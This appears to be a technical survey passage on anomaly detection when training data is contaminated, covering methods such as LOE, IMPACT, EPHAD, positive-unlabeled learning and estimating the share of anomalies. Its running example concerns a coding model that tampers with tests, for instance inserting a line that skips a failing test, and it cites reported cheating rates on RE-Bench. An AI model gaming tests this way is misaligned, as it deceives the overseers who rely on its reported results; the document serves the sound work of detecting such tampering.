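| Contamination rate | Blind training | Refinement | LOE, hard labels | LOE, soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
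| About 30% | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

At 30% contamination, the detector trained with hard labels did little better than guessing. Qiu and colleagues warn that hard labels can lead to overfitting when the method mistakes normal examples for anomalies. Soft labels beat blind training at every contamination rate in this test, so they seem safer when nobody can check the guessed labels.

LOE continues to treat some anomalies as normal if the assumed contamination rate is too low, and pushes normal examples away if it is too high. On CIFAR-10, an error of five percentage points in the assumed rate lowered hard LOE's AUROC by at most 1.4 points, and it still did better than blind training. Soft LOE also beat blind training throughout, and was especially robust to rates that were too high.

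The same error could matter more where anomalies are rarer. If 1% of the 10,000 unread coding runs are tampered with and the developer assumes 6%, LOE has to label about 600 runs as anomalies, and at least 500 of those are normal.

### Relabeling examples that do harm

LOE uses each example's own losses to decide whether to relabel it. *IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the example's effect on the model's performance on other data. It needs more information than LOE because it uses ten labeled anomalies of each known kind and a separate validation set. It treats all other training data as normal at first.

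One could measure an example's effect by removing it, training again and comparing the loss on the validation set. With thousands of examples this would take far too long, so *IMPACT* uses a shortcut called an influence function:

influence = −(gradient of the validation loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example's loss)

A gradient describes how a loss changes as the network's weights change, and the matrix H describes how quickly the gradient of the training loss changes. If an example's influence is positive, giving it more weight in training would raise the validation loss, and removing it from a training set of N examples would lower that loss by about influence/N.

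Relabeling the example as an anomaly should help twice as much as removing it. In a simplified version of the loss, an example labeled normal pushes its own score down, and one labeled as an anomaly pushes its score up until it reaches a set margin. Relabeling replaces a push in the wrong direction with an equal push in the right one, so the predicted gain is 2 × influence/N. *IMPACT* therefore relabels every supposedly normal example with a positive influence as an anomaly. It also creates artificial anomalies by altering the internal features of normal examples that contribute least to a low validation loss.

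Zhou and colleagues tested the method on eight collections of time series, including heart and brain recordings, each with 2% contamination. AUROC ranged from 0.592 to 0.920, higher than that of any of the 14 other methods. They give no figures for clean training, but they did vary the treatment of the suspected anomalies:

| Treatment of the suspected anomalies | Loss of AUROC compared with relabeling |
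| --- | --- |
| Dropped | 0.2 to 1.9 points |
| Kept as normal examples | 1.2 to 11.5 points |
| Random examples relabeled instead | 4.4 to 10.5 points |

Most of the benefit came from no longer treating these examples as normal. Relabeling added less than one might expect from the factor of two, and relabeling the wrong examples was harmful. On seven of the eight collections, random relabeling did more damage than keeping the suspected anomalies as normal examples.

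Whether *IMPACT* relabels the right examples depends on the validation set, because an example that raises the validation loss is not necessarily an anomaly. For example, if the validation set contains only easy honest repairs, a hard but honest repair in the training data may raise the validation loss, and *IMPACT* would relabel it as tampering.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

All these methods require access to the training process. A developer who buys a finished detector, or cannot afford to train one again, can only work with its scores. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, propose a method for this case called EPHAD. It combines the detector's score with evidence from another source:

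adjusted anomaly score = original anomaly score − evidence/β

The evidence is a number from the other source that is higher for examples that look normal. A smaller value of the parameter β gives it more influence. In the coding case, a language model could read each run and rate its honesty from 0 to 1. Suppose a tampered run has an original score of 2.0 and a rating of 0.2, while an odd but honest run has a score of 2.5 and a rating of 0.9. With β = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.6 and 0.7, so the tampered run now looks more suspicious than the honest one.

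The formula comes from probability densities. If the original score is the negative logarithm of a density that the detector learned from contaminated data, the adjustment multiplies that density by exp(evidence/β) and rescales it. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the new density is closer to that of normal data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, exactly when:

average of evidence/β over normal data > log(average of exp(evidence/β) over the learned density)

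Evidence that is the same for every example makes the two sides of the condition equal and changes nothing. Evidence that is 1 for all normal examples and 0 for all anomalies satisfies the condition. But a user without labels cannot check whether the condition holds, because computing the left side requires knowing which examples are normal.

For images, the evidence came from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, which compares an image with descriptions such as "flawless cable" and "damaged cable". For a solar power plant, the evidence came from two rules: the temperature should not change much from one thermal image to the next and should stay near the day's average. The table gives some of the AUROC results at 10% contamination, with β = 0.5 for the image tests. All the detectors in the table are published neural-network methods.

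| Data and detector | Detector alone | Evidence alone | EPHAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, CFLOW | 0.655 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Industrial parts (ViSA), FastFlow | 0.778 | 0.745 | 0.803 |
| Simulated solar plant images, ForecastAD | 0.905 | 0.695 | 0.935 |
| Metal parts (MPDD), ULSAD | 0.777 | 0.600 | 0.728 |
| Industrial parts (RealIAD), RD | 0.891 | 0.657 | 0.694 |

CLIP did better on CIFAR-10 without the contaminated detector, which makes the large gain there less impressive. The solar plant result supports the method better. The same detector reached 0.949 when trained on clean data, and the two rules, though weak on their own, recovered about two thirds of the performance lost to contamination. On the last two data sets, weak evidence made a good detector worse.

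The right β also depends on the scale of the scores. In a test on handwritten digits, β = 0.5 barely changed one detector's AUROC but lowered isolation forest's from 0.819 to 0.556, probably because their scores have different ranges. Patra and Ben Taieb propose setting β automatically, giving more weight to whichever source appears more confident. With this method, isolation forest's AUROC fell only to 0.795. In most cases, though, the method did about as well as the fixed value or slightly worse.

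A direct comparison of EPHAD with LOE gave mixed results. With NTL as the detector, EPHAD reached 0.987 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.947 for soft LOE. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which CLIP is weak, EPHAD reached only 0.790, below both soft LOE (0.916) and blind training (0.902).

### When anomalies are common or alike

Blind training, refinement and LOE all work best if anomalies are few, differ from one another, and are harder for the network to fit than ordinary data. Anomalies are often few in benchmarks. Patra and Ben Taieb cite an analysis of 57 data sets in the ADBench collection, in which nearly 70% of the data sets contained less than 10% anomalies and the median was 5%. But METR's figures for the early version of o3 imply cheating in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which is as high as the contamination rate at which hard LOE failed on the walkway videos.

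The anomalies in these experiments are also varied. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they come from nine classes. In the MVTec and tabular tests of LOE, the researchers spread the anomalies out by adding large random noise to each hidden one. When a coding model keeps repeating one shortcut, the anomalies lack this variety.

Suppose 1,000 unread runs contain 900 routine honest repairs, 20 unusual honest ones and 80 tampered ones. In the unusual runs, the test was wrong and the model corrected it, differently each time. In the tampered runs, the model always inserted the same line, which skips the failing test. The detector scores each run by its distance from the fifth-nearest other run in the training data.

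| Kind of run | Number | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine honest repair | 900 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Unusual honest repair | 20 | 4 or more |
| Tampered | 80 | 0.1 |

The developer drops the 2% of runs with the highest scores and refits the detector. This removes all 20 unusual honest runs and none of the tampered ones, so the contamination rate rises from 8% to 8.2%. The tampered runs still score 0.1 because all their neighbours remain. Dropping 10% instead would also remove 80 routine runs and raise the rate to 8.9%. The refitted detector raises an alarm when a model honestly corrects a faulty test, but not when it skips one.

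If the developer relabels the top 2% instead, the 20 honest runs become examples of tampering. The method of Ulmer and colleagues can also mistake honest runs for tampering. Leaving out one tampered run changes little if many copies of it remain in the training subset, but leaving out an unusual honest run can change more because it has no copies. Choosing subsets by time may help. In their tests on machines, each subset covered a continuous stretch of time. If a coding model began using its shortcut late in training, subsets from earlier stages would contain no tampered runs, and models trained on those subsets would probably predict tampered runs badly.

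Real detectors sometimes fit anomalies too well. PatchCore stores features of its training images and compares new images with them. Patra and Ben Taieb tested it on ViSA with 10% contamination, and some defective images were in both the training and test data. Its AUROC was 0.272, far worse than guessing, presumably because the defects in the test images matched features it had stored from the same images. The copies in this test were exact, but near-identical tampering could have a similar effect.

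Relabeling can work even when similar anomalies cluster together. Qiu and colleagues illustrate LOE with 90 normal points and 10 anomalies in two small, tight clusters. Blind training treated the anomalies as normal, refinement removed some of them, and LOE separated them clearly from the normal points. However, the researchers had made the task easier by placing the network's three internal units at the centres of the normal data and the two clusters.

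Similarity can even help once LOE has labeled part of a cluster correctly, because pushing a few members away also pushes the others. The result may then depend on where training starts. On one tabular data set of handwritten digits, soft LOE averaged an F1 score of 59% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, so it must have done very well in some runs and failed in others.

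Finally, suppose the 80 similar runs had all made the same honest repair, such as replacing a function that a software library had renamed. They could form a cluster just as tight and as far from the routine repairs. A method that uses only the unread runs would have to treat the two clusters alike, however well it was trained. To tell them apart, it would need information from outside the pool, such as a reviewer's labels or independent evidence of the kind EPHAD uses.

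## What does a trusted set add to an unlabeled pool?

A trusted set of 200 checked runs can help distinguish a cluster of tampered runs from a cluster of identical honest repairs, which the unread runs alone cannot do. If 8% of honest runs make the same repair, about 16 of the 200 checked runs should contain it. A shortcut that appears in 8% of the unread runs but in none of the checked ones is very probably not honest behaviour. If 8% of honest runs took that shortcut, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 200 honest runs would be less than one in ten million.

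The comparison is weaker for rare behaviour. A repair that appears in only 1% of honest runs has a 13% chance of being absent from all 200, and would then look just like tampering.

### Telling trusted examples from pool examples

The simplest way to use both sets is to train a standard classifier with the trusted examples as one class and the whole pool as the other. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) proves that an ideal classifier of this kind ranks examples exactly as the best possible anomaly detector would, even though most of the pool is ordinary too. This requires the trusted set to be a random sample of ordinary data and the pool to contain some anomalies. An earlier version of the result appeared in *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009).

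The proof uses the likelihood ratio r, which is how much more probable an example is among anomalies than among ordinary data. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the detector that flags the examples with the highest r catches the most anomalies at any given false alarm rate. Nobody can compute r without examples of anomalies. But dividing the mixture formula for the pool by the density of ordinary data gives:

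pool density / trusted density = 1 − π + πr

The right side increases with r, so ranking examples by the ratio on the left gives the same order as ranking them by r. The user doesn't need to know π or what the anomalies look like.

If both classes have equal weight in training, the ideal classifier outputs the pool density divided by the sum of the two densities. The table shows the result for an example that is 50 times as probable among anomalies as among ordinary data.

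| Anomaly share π | Classifier output | Chance that a pool example like this is an anomaly | Output for an example that is never an anomaly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.855 | 84.7% | 0.474 |
| 1% | 0.598 | 33.6% | 0.497 |
| 0.1% | 0.512 | 4.8% | 0.500 |

The suspicious example ranks above the ordinary one in every row, but at an anomaly share of 0.1% the outputs differ by only 0.012. A real classifier trained on limited data can easily make larger errors. The output is also not the probability of an anomaly, since about 95% of examples with an output of 0.512 are ordinary.

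### Anomalies among typical examples

A low-density detector flags examples where ordinary data is rare. Blanchard and colleagues show that this is the best rule only if anomalies are spread evenly over the region where ordinary data occurs. If anomalies are distributed differently, the detector can do arbitrarily badly.

Suppose a detector measures one feature of each run, and honest values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of the 10,000 unread runs, 100 are tampered, with values spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. Honest runs are most common around these values, so a low-density detector gives the tampered runs the lowest anomaly scores, and its AUROC is about 0.02.

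About 4.0% of honest runs fall in this narrow band. In the pool, the band contains about 395 honest runs and the 100 tampered ones, or 4.9% of the total. An ideal classifier would detect this excess and rank the band above everything else, for an AUROC of 0.98. It could not tell the tampered runs from the honest ones inside the band, so only one in five of the runs it flagged there would be tampered. Detection also depends on how many tampered runs there are, because a single one in the band would look normal to either detector.

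The theorem covers only anomalies like those in the pool. If a model later uses a shortcut that appears in none of the unread runs, the classifier has not been trained to give it a high score. A low-density detector may still catch the shortcut if it looks unusual.

### How much data the comparison needs

In that example, 200 trusted runs are too few to detect the excess. About eight of them would fall in the band, give or take three, compared with about ten if the trusted runs had the same share there as the pool. Even a developer who knew where to look would need roughly 7,000 trusted runs for the difference to reach three standard errors.

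The cause is the factor π in the formula. The accounting for a contaminated reference set also applies to the pool:

share of the pool flagged = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × catch rate

Suppose two detectors each flag 5% of honest runs, and 1% of the runs in a pool are tampered. If one detector flags 5.95% of the pool and the other flags 5.50%, the first catches every tampered run and the second catches only 55% of them. A gap of 0.45 percentage points in the pool therefore corresponds to 45 points in the catch rate. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, in general, a shortfall in separating trusted from pool examples can become a shortfall 1/π times as large in catching anomalies, where π is the fraction of the pool that is anomalous.

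The same formula lets a developer compare detectors without any labeled anomalies, since if two detectors have equal false alarm rates, the better one flags more of the pool. It also gives a lower limit on the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector flags 5% of trusted runs and 5.95% of the pool, at least 1 − 5/5.95, or 16%, of its alarms in the pool are correct, whatever π is. But both uses require precise rates. With 200 trusted runs, the measured false alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the 0.95-point difference between the two rates.

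AUROC shrinks in the same way when the pool stands in for the anomalies:

measured AUROC = π × true AUROC + (1 − π) × 0.5

At an anomaly share of π = 1%, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.5045. A developer who saw this number might discard the detector as useless. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such measurements if π is known.

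Blanchard and colleagues also give a bound on how many more anomalies a trained classifier misses than the best one of its type. Apart from logarithmic terms, the bound is proportional to:

(1/π) × (√(V/n) + √(V/m))

n is the size of the pool, m is the number of trusted examples, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. If π falls from 10% to 1%, keeping the same guarantee takes about 100 times as many pool examples and 100 times as many trusted ones. Collecting more unread runs would hardly help the developer in the coding case, because the term for the 200 trusted runs is seven times as large as the term for the pool.

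A large neural network is flexible enough to memorise which 200 runs are trusted and output nearly 1 for every run in the pool, honest or tampered. Its training loss is then close to zero, but its ranking of the pool is useless. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on photographs in which the scores of the two true classes became less separable as this kind of training continued. Stopping training early or using a simple probe reduces the problem. The developer can also divide the data into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so that no run is scored by a network that memorised it.

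### Theory and practice on 18 data sets

Blanchard and colleagues compared the two approaches on 18 public data sets, with trusted sets of about 60 to a few thousand examples. They used half of the test data, mixed to a chosen share of anomalies, as the pool and measured AUROC on the other half. Both detectors estimated densities by placing a small bell curve on each example and summing the curves. The low-density detector used only the trusted set, while the comparison detector divided the pool density by the trusted density.

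| Data set (number of features) | Low density only | Comparison, π = 50% | π = 20% | π = 10% | π = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banana (2) | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| Thyroid (5) | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.590 |
| Heart (13) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Waveform (21) | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Splice (60) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
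| Mushrooms (112) | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.566 |

At an anomaly share of 50%, the comparison beat the low-density detector on 14 of the 18 data sets. At 10% it did so on only seven, although in theory it is the better method at any share above zero. Some of the pools were so small that they contained fewer than ten anomalies.

All seven of those wins came on data sets with at least 20 features, and the comparison lost on every data set with fewer. Low-density detection assumes that anomalies are spread evenly, and Blanchard and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails as the number of features grows. On the splice data, low-density detection did worse than guessing, so the anomalies there must have been mostly where ordinary data is dense. The wins on data with more features are encouraging for detectors that use activations, which have far more features still, although a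 more complex classifier also needs more data.

If the pool contains no anomalies, comparing it with the trusted set means comparing two samples from the same distribution, and the AUROC is close to 0.5. Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that adds artificial points to the pool, spread evenly over the region of the data. These points make the classifier a low-density detector unless the pool has enough real anomalies to outweigh them. When anomalies made up 10% or 20% of the pool, the version with half as many artificial points as pool examples had the best average rank of the five methods tested. On the waveform data at 20%, it reached an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.839 for the plain comparison and 0.761 for the low-density detector.

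The hybrid may not work as well with activations. Points drawn evenly from a space with thousands of dimensions would nearly all lie far from any real example, so the classifier would learn little from them about where real data becomes sparse. Blanchard and colleagues note that the artificial points can come from another distribution if the user has some idea of what anomalies look like.

### From a ranking to a probability

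A ranking is enough if reviewers simply read the most suspicious runs first. A developer who wants to discard every run that is more likely tampered than honest needs a probability. In 2008, Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave a simple correction. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, state it as follows, with "ordinary" here as the labeled class:

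chance that an example is ordinary = chance that it is labeled / c

The label frequency c is the share of all ordinary examples that have a label. If 100 of the 10,000 unread runs are tampered, the pool has 9,900 honest runs and the trusted set has 200, so c is 200/10,100, or 1.98%. Suppose a classifier trained on all 10,200 runs, without reweighting the classes, gives a run a 1.32% chance of being in the trusted set. Dividing by c gives a 67% chance that the run is honest. The classifier's output is low mostly because people have checked so few runs.

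Dividing every output by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged but makes errors larger. If an honest run's output were 2.5% instead of 1.98%, its estimated chance of being honest would be 126%.

The correction also requires c, which a user can calculate from π but cannot count directly. The labeled examples must also be a random sample of their class. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses the case where they are a biased sample.

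### Estimating the loss on anomalies without labels

Instead of correcting a classifier's outputs, a developer can correct the loss that it minimises in training. With full labels, the average loss, or risk, would be:

risk = (1 − π) × A + π × B

A is the average loss on ordinary examples and B the average loss on anomalies. The trusted set gives an estimate of A, but there are no labeled anomalies from which to estimate B. The pool can supply it indirectly. Give every example the label "anomalous", and write P for the resulting average loss over the pool and T for that over the trusted set. Because the pool is a mixture, P = (1 − π)T + πB, and therefore:

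risk = (1 − π)A + [P − (1 − π)T]

Du Plessis and colleagues developed this estimate in 2014 and 2015. It is unbiased, meaning that for a fixed classifier it equals the true risk on average over random samples. Training, however, fits the classifier to the particular sample.

The term in brackets stands for πB, which cannot be negative. A flexible network can make the estimate negative by memorising the trusted set. Suppose π is 1% and the network assigns a probability of tampering of 0.001 to every trusted run and 0.99 to every pool run. The usual logarithmic loss is then 0.001 for A, 0.01 for P and 6.91 for T, so the estimated risk is −6.83. If the probability for trusted runs falls to 0.0001, the estimate falls to −9.11. Training can keep lowering the estimate without limit, even though the network labels every honest run in the pool as tampered.

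Kiryo and colleagues proposed the standard remedy in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), which is to replace the term in brackets with zero whenever it is negative:

risk = (1 − π)A + max(0, P − (1 − π)T)

Making T larger no longer lowers the risk once the term reaches zero. Another version takes the absolute value of the term, so training pushes a negative value back up towards zero.

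Neither version adds information about rare anomalies. If π is 1% and the average loss on anomalies is 0.5, the term should be 0.005. With 200 trusted runs whose losses have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of T alone is 0.07, which is 14 times as large. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops another non-negative estimate for data in which one class is much smaller than the other and the hidden examples of the labeled class are hard to separate from the rest.

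### Picking likely anomalies out of the pool

Garg and colleagues report that both Elkan and Noto's correction and the unbiased estimate fail badly with models that can overfit. Their alternative removes most of the ordinary examples from the pool during training, so that the network has no reason to memorise them. With the trusted examples as the labeled class, it works like this:

1. Train a classifier for a while to tell trusted examples from the pool.
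2. Rank the pool by how anomalous each example looks to the classifier. Keep the top share π and set the rest aside.
3. Train for one pass with the trusted examples as ordinary, with total weight 1 − π, and the kept ones as anomalous, with total weight π.
4. Rank the whole pool again and repeat.

Unlike LOE, which treats the rest of the data as normal, this method takes its normal examples only from the trusted set, so it does not train the network to treat tampered runs as normal when the ranking misses them. It still needs a good initial ranking. If 1% of the 10,000 unread runs are tampered, the method keeps 100 runs, and if most of those are unusual honest repairs, the network learns to flag honest repairs. On image and text data, Garg and colleagues found that the method outperformed earlier ones, including the non-negative estimate.

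*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to find inputs unlike a model's training data. Its method, Separate And Learn (SAL), picks candidate outliers from an unlabeled mixture, then trains a classifier to tell them from labeled normal data. Blanchard and colleagues had criticised older procedures of this type as heuristic and sensitive to the first choice of examples. Du and colleagues prove that SAL can pick candidates with small error rates, and that this limits the final classifier's errors on new data. They also report the best results to date on common benchmarks. The proof matters more here than the benchmark results, because a user without labeled anomalies cannot directly check the candidates.

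### Adding a few labeled anomalies

The PU estimate also works when the trusted examples are anomalies instead of normal data. *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* uses labeled anomalies and no trusted normal examples. It estimates the loss on normal data by subtracting the labeled anomalies' share of the loss from the pool's loss, and applies this estimate to existing detectors, including Deep SVDD.

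The training data for four of the image collections contained an unlabeled pool of 4,500 normal images and 250 anomalies, plus 250 labeled anomalies. The test data also included a kind of anomaly absent from training. The table compares the new version of Deep SVDD with three other methods on two of those collections and two medical ones. Deep SAD treats the whole unlabeled pool as normal, SOEL extends LOE to use labels, and the PU classifier uses the non-negative estimate without an anomaly detector.

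| Images | Deep SAD | SOEL | PU classifier | Deep SVDD with the PU estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.652 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.726 | 0.775 | 0.693 | 0.803 |
| Bowel tissue (PathMNIST) | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | 0.823 | 0.856 | 0.614 | 0.857 |

The PU classifier did worst on CIFAR-10 and the retinal scans. It learns a boundary between normal images and the known anomalies, and a new kind of anomaly can fall on the normal side. A detector that models normal data is less prone to this error, so combining the two approaches makes sense for tampering, where new shortcuts are likely. The gains were not universal, though. On the retinal scans, a plain autoencoder, which scores images by how badly it reconstructs them, reached 0.860 without labels.

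The method needs the share of anomalies as an input, and the researchers set it to 10%. The actual share among the unlabeled images was 5.3% (250 of 4,750). The detector still performed well, and in further tests it was less sensitive to this setting than SOEL.

Lv, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Contamination-Resilient Anomaly Detection via Adversarial Learning on Partially-Observed Normal and Anomalous Data*, supplement a contaminated pool with small samples of known normal and anomalous examples. They use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator learns to tell two groups apart. The first group mixes the pool with the trusted normal examples, and the second mixes the generator's output with the labeled anomalies. Training adjusts the generator until the two groups match.

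If 20% of the pool is anomalous and the first group is half pool and half trusted examples, anomalies make up 10% of that group. If labeled anomalies make up more than 10% of the second group, that group already has too many anomalies, and the generator can improve the match only by producing normal examples. Lv and colleagues prove that the generator then reproduces the normal data, provided that normal and anomalous examples never overlap. If the labeled anomalies cover only some of the kinds of anomalies in the pool, the generator also learns to produce the other kinds. Giving more weight to trusted examples reduces this effect.

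Because the samples are small, the discriminator could memorise them. To prevent this, the method randomly swaps some labels of the trusted and anomalous examples during training, and swaps more when the discriminator separates the two samples too well.

In the image tests, three categories were normal and the labeled anomalies came from only one of the other categories. The trusted sample was 5% of the size of the pool, and the anomalous sample was 1%. The table gives AUROC at the lowest and highest contamination rates. Deep SVDD used no labels, and AA-BiGAN, an earlier adversarial network, used only the labeled anomalies.

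| Data | Contamination rate | Deep SVDD | AA-BiGAN | Lv and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5% | 0.713 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30% | 0.638 | 0.799 | 0.878 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 2.5% | 0.655 | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 10% | 0.584 | 0.836 | 0.917 |
| Human movement (HAR) | 1% | 0.854 | 0.952 | 0.971 |
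| Human movement (HAR) | 20% | 0.624 | 0.883 | 0.893 |

Very small auxiliary samples also helped. On the digits, AUROC was 0.874 with samples of ten examples and 0.914 with samples of 50. In a separate test, the method scored 0.840 without auxiliary samples, 0.882 with them, and 0.906 with label swapping added.

We can't tell from these results how much the trusted examples contributed. The competing methods had no trusted sample, and the test without extra data left out both the trusted and the anomalous samples. A developer with 200 checked runs and no confirmed case of tampering would need a comparison between the pool alone and the pool plus trusted examples, which these results don't include.

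## Can the share of anomalies in the pool be estimated?

The PU risk, the label frequency c and Garg and colleagues' method of picking out likely anomalies all require the anomaly share π. The share also affects which runs count as more likely tampered than honest. For an example in the pool,

chance that it is ordinary = (1 − π) × trusted density / pool density

Suppose some kind of run is 1.9 times as common in the pool as among the trusted runs. Such a run has a 52% chance of being honest if π is 1%, so the developer keeps it, but only a 47% chance if π is 10%, so the developer discards it. An overseer may use the share simply to find out whether tampering is a problem at all.

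### The smallest share that fits the data

Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 unread runs are honest and 1,000 are tampered, so π is 10%. Suppose also that tampered runs imitate honest ones fairly well. Some features are rarer among tampered runs, but no combination of features is less than 0.2 times as likely among them as among honest runs. The anomalous distribution is then a mixture of 20% ordinary data and 80% something else, and the pool is:

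0.9 × ordinary + 0.1 × (0.2 × ordinary + 0.8 × rest) = 0.92 × ordinary + 0.08 × rest

The same data could come from 9,200 honest runs and 800 tampered ones, and collecting more runs would not reveal the true share of tampered runs. Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, prove that the data are consistent with every share of ordinary runs from zero, where the whole pool is anomalies, up to the largest possible share, here 92%.

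The data therefore determine only the largest amount of the trusted distribution that fits inside the pool. If r_min is the smallest value of the likelihood ratio r, then:

largest ordinary share = smallest value of (pool density / trusted density) = 1 − π + π × r_min

smallest anomaly share = π × (1 − r_min)

In the example, r_min is 0.2 and the smallest anomaly share is 8%. That share would be 1% if r_min were 0.9, and zero if tampered runs had the same distribution as honest ones. It would also be zero for a developer who recorded only the test results, because every run in the pool passed.

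The smallest share equals the true share if r_min is zero. This condition, called irreducibility, means that some kind of ordinary example never occurs among the anomalies. It holds for tampering with the tests or their configuration if the features record what the model touched, because a run in which the model never touched them cannot have altered them. It fails if a model can also cheat without touching them, in runs that otherwise look like any honest run.

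Ordinary examples of that kind may also exist only in the limit. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means. Irreducibility holds if the ordinary values are spread at least as widely as the anomalous ones, because anomalies then become vanishingly rare by comparison far enough out on one side. It can fail if the anomalies are more spread out, as textbook outliers are. With equal means and standard deviations of 1 for ordinary values and 2 for anomalies, r is never below 0.5, so the smallest share is only half the true one.

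### A lower bound from any detector

Blanchard and colleagues show that any detector gives a lower bound on the anomaly share:

π ≥ (share of the pool flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

A detector can at best flag every anomaly in the pool, and any other alarms are false. One of the detectors in the previous section flagged 5% of honest runs and 5.95% of the pool, which gives a lower bound of 1% on the share of anomalies, the true share in that example. The weaker detector flagged 5.5% of the pool, which gives a lower bound of 0.5%.

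Rates measured in practice have sampling error. Accounting for this error in both rates gives a lower confidence bound on the share of anomalies, and if the bound is above zero, the developer can conclude that the pool contains anomalies. The 200 trusted runs are too few to support that conclusion with either detector.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can give a useful upper bound on the share of anomalies for every possible distribution, except where the number of possible examples is finite. Anomalies can be arbitrarily hard to tell from ordinary data, so "we can never be sure that there are no novelties". An overseer can therefore report that at least 8% of runs have been tampered with, but an estimate of zero is poor evidence that none have.

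*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) makes a stronger assumption, that the ratio between the two densities has a particular structure. The error in the estimated share then has a known, approximately normal distribution in large samples, which allows a confidence interval with an upper limit. The interval is reliable only if the assumed structure holds, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a new form of tampering.

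Harmless differences between the trusted runs and the honest runs in the pool count as anomalies and can push even the lower bound above the true share. Tampered runs that the reviewers missed in the trusted set lower the estimate. If 2% of the trusted runs and 10% of the pool were tampered with, the largest ordinary share would be 0.90/0.98, or 91.8%, and the estimated anomaly share would be 8.2% instead of 10%.

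Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, show how to correct for this if irreducibility holds in both directions, so that some kind of anomaly also never occurs among ordinary examples. The user then measures the largest amount of the pool's distribution that fits inside the trusted set as well. Here that is 2/10, or 20%. Together, the two measurements recover the true shares of anomalies, 10% in the pool and 2% in the trusted set.

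### Counting true null hypotheses

Statisticians face the same problem when they test thousands of hypotheses at once, such as whether each of 40,000 genes is more active in one group of patients than in another. They want to know how many of the null hypotheses, which state that there is no difference, are true. In the coding case, the null hypothesis for each unread run is that the run is honest, and the conformal p-value tests it.

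The p-values of honest runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of tampered runs are mostly small if the detector works. Large p-values therefore come mainly from honest runs. Suppose 4,600 of the 10,000 unread runs have a p-value above 0.5. About half of the honest runs should be in this group, so there are at most about 9,200 honest runs and at least about 800 tampered ones. In the running example, the group could consist of 4,500 honest runs and 100 tampered ones that the detector scored as typical.

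John Storey proposed an estimate of this kind in 2002. Lin and Long (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show that the estimator of Blanchard and colleagues is a variant of it with a different cutoff. The older methods need a single number for each example and a known distribution for that number when the null hypothesis is true. Lin and Long get the number from a classifier trained to tell trusted examples from the pool, and learn its distribution from the trusted examples. They prove that the scores of an ideal classifier have the same smallest anomaly share as the full data. Jain and colleagues prove a similar result and add that the scores need not be accurate probabilities if they rank the examples correctly.

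In multiple testing, statisticians use an estimate of the share of anomalies to make tests less cautious. A standard procedure by Benjamini and Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below a target. That expected share is at most the target times the share of true null hypotheses, which here are honest runs. If 92% of runs are honest, a target of 10% gives at most 9.2%. A developer who knew the share of honest runs could raise the target slightly, but would gain little when anomalies are rare.

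### Best Bin Estimation

A cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. A higher one leaves fewer anomalies among the typical-looking examples, but also fewer examples to count. Best Bin Estimation (BBE), the method of Garg and colleagues, chooses the cutoff from the data:

1. Train a classifier to tell trusted examples from the pool, and hold back some examples of both kinds.
2. Score the held-back examples, with higher scores for those that look more like trusted ones.
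3. For each possible cutoff, put all examples that score at least that high in a "top bin". Work out what share of the trusted examples and what share of the pool it contains.
4. Divide the pool's share by the trusted share. The result is an estimate of the ordinary share.
5. Compute an upper confidence bound for each ratio, choose the bin with the lowest bound, and report the ratio for that bin.

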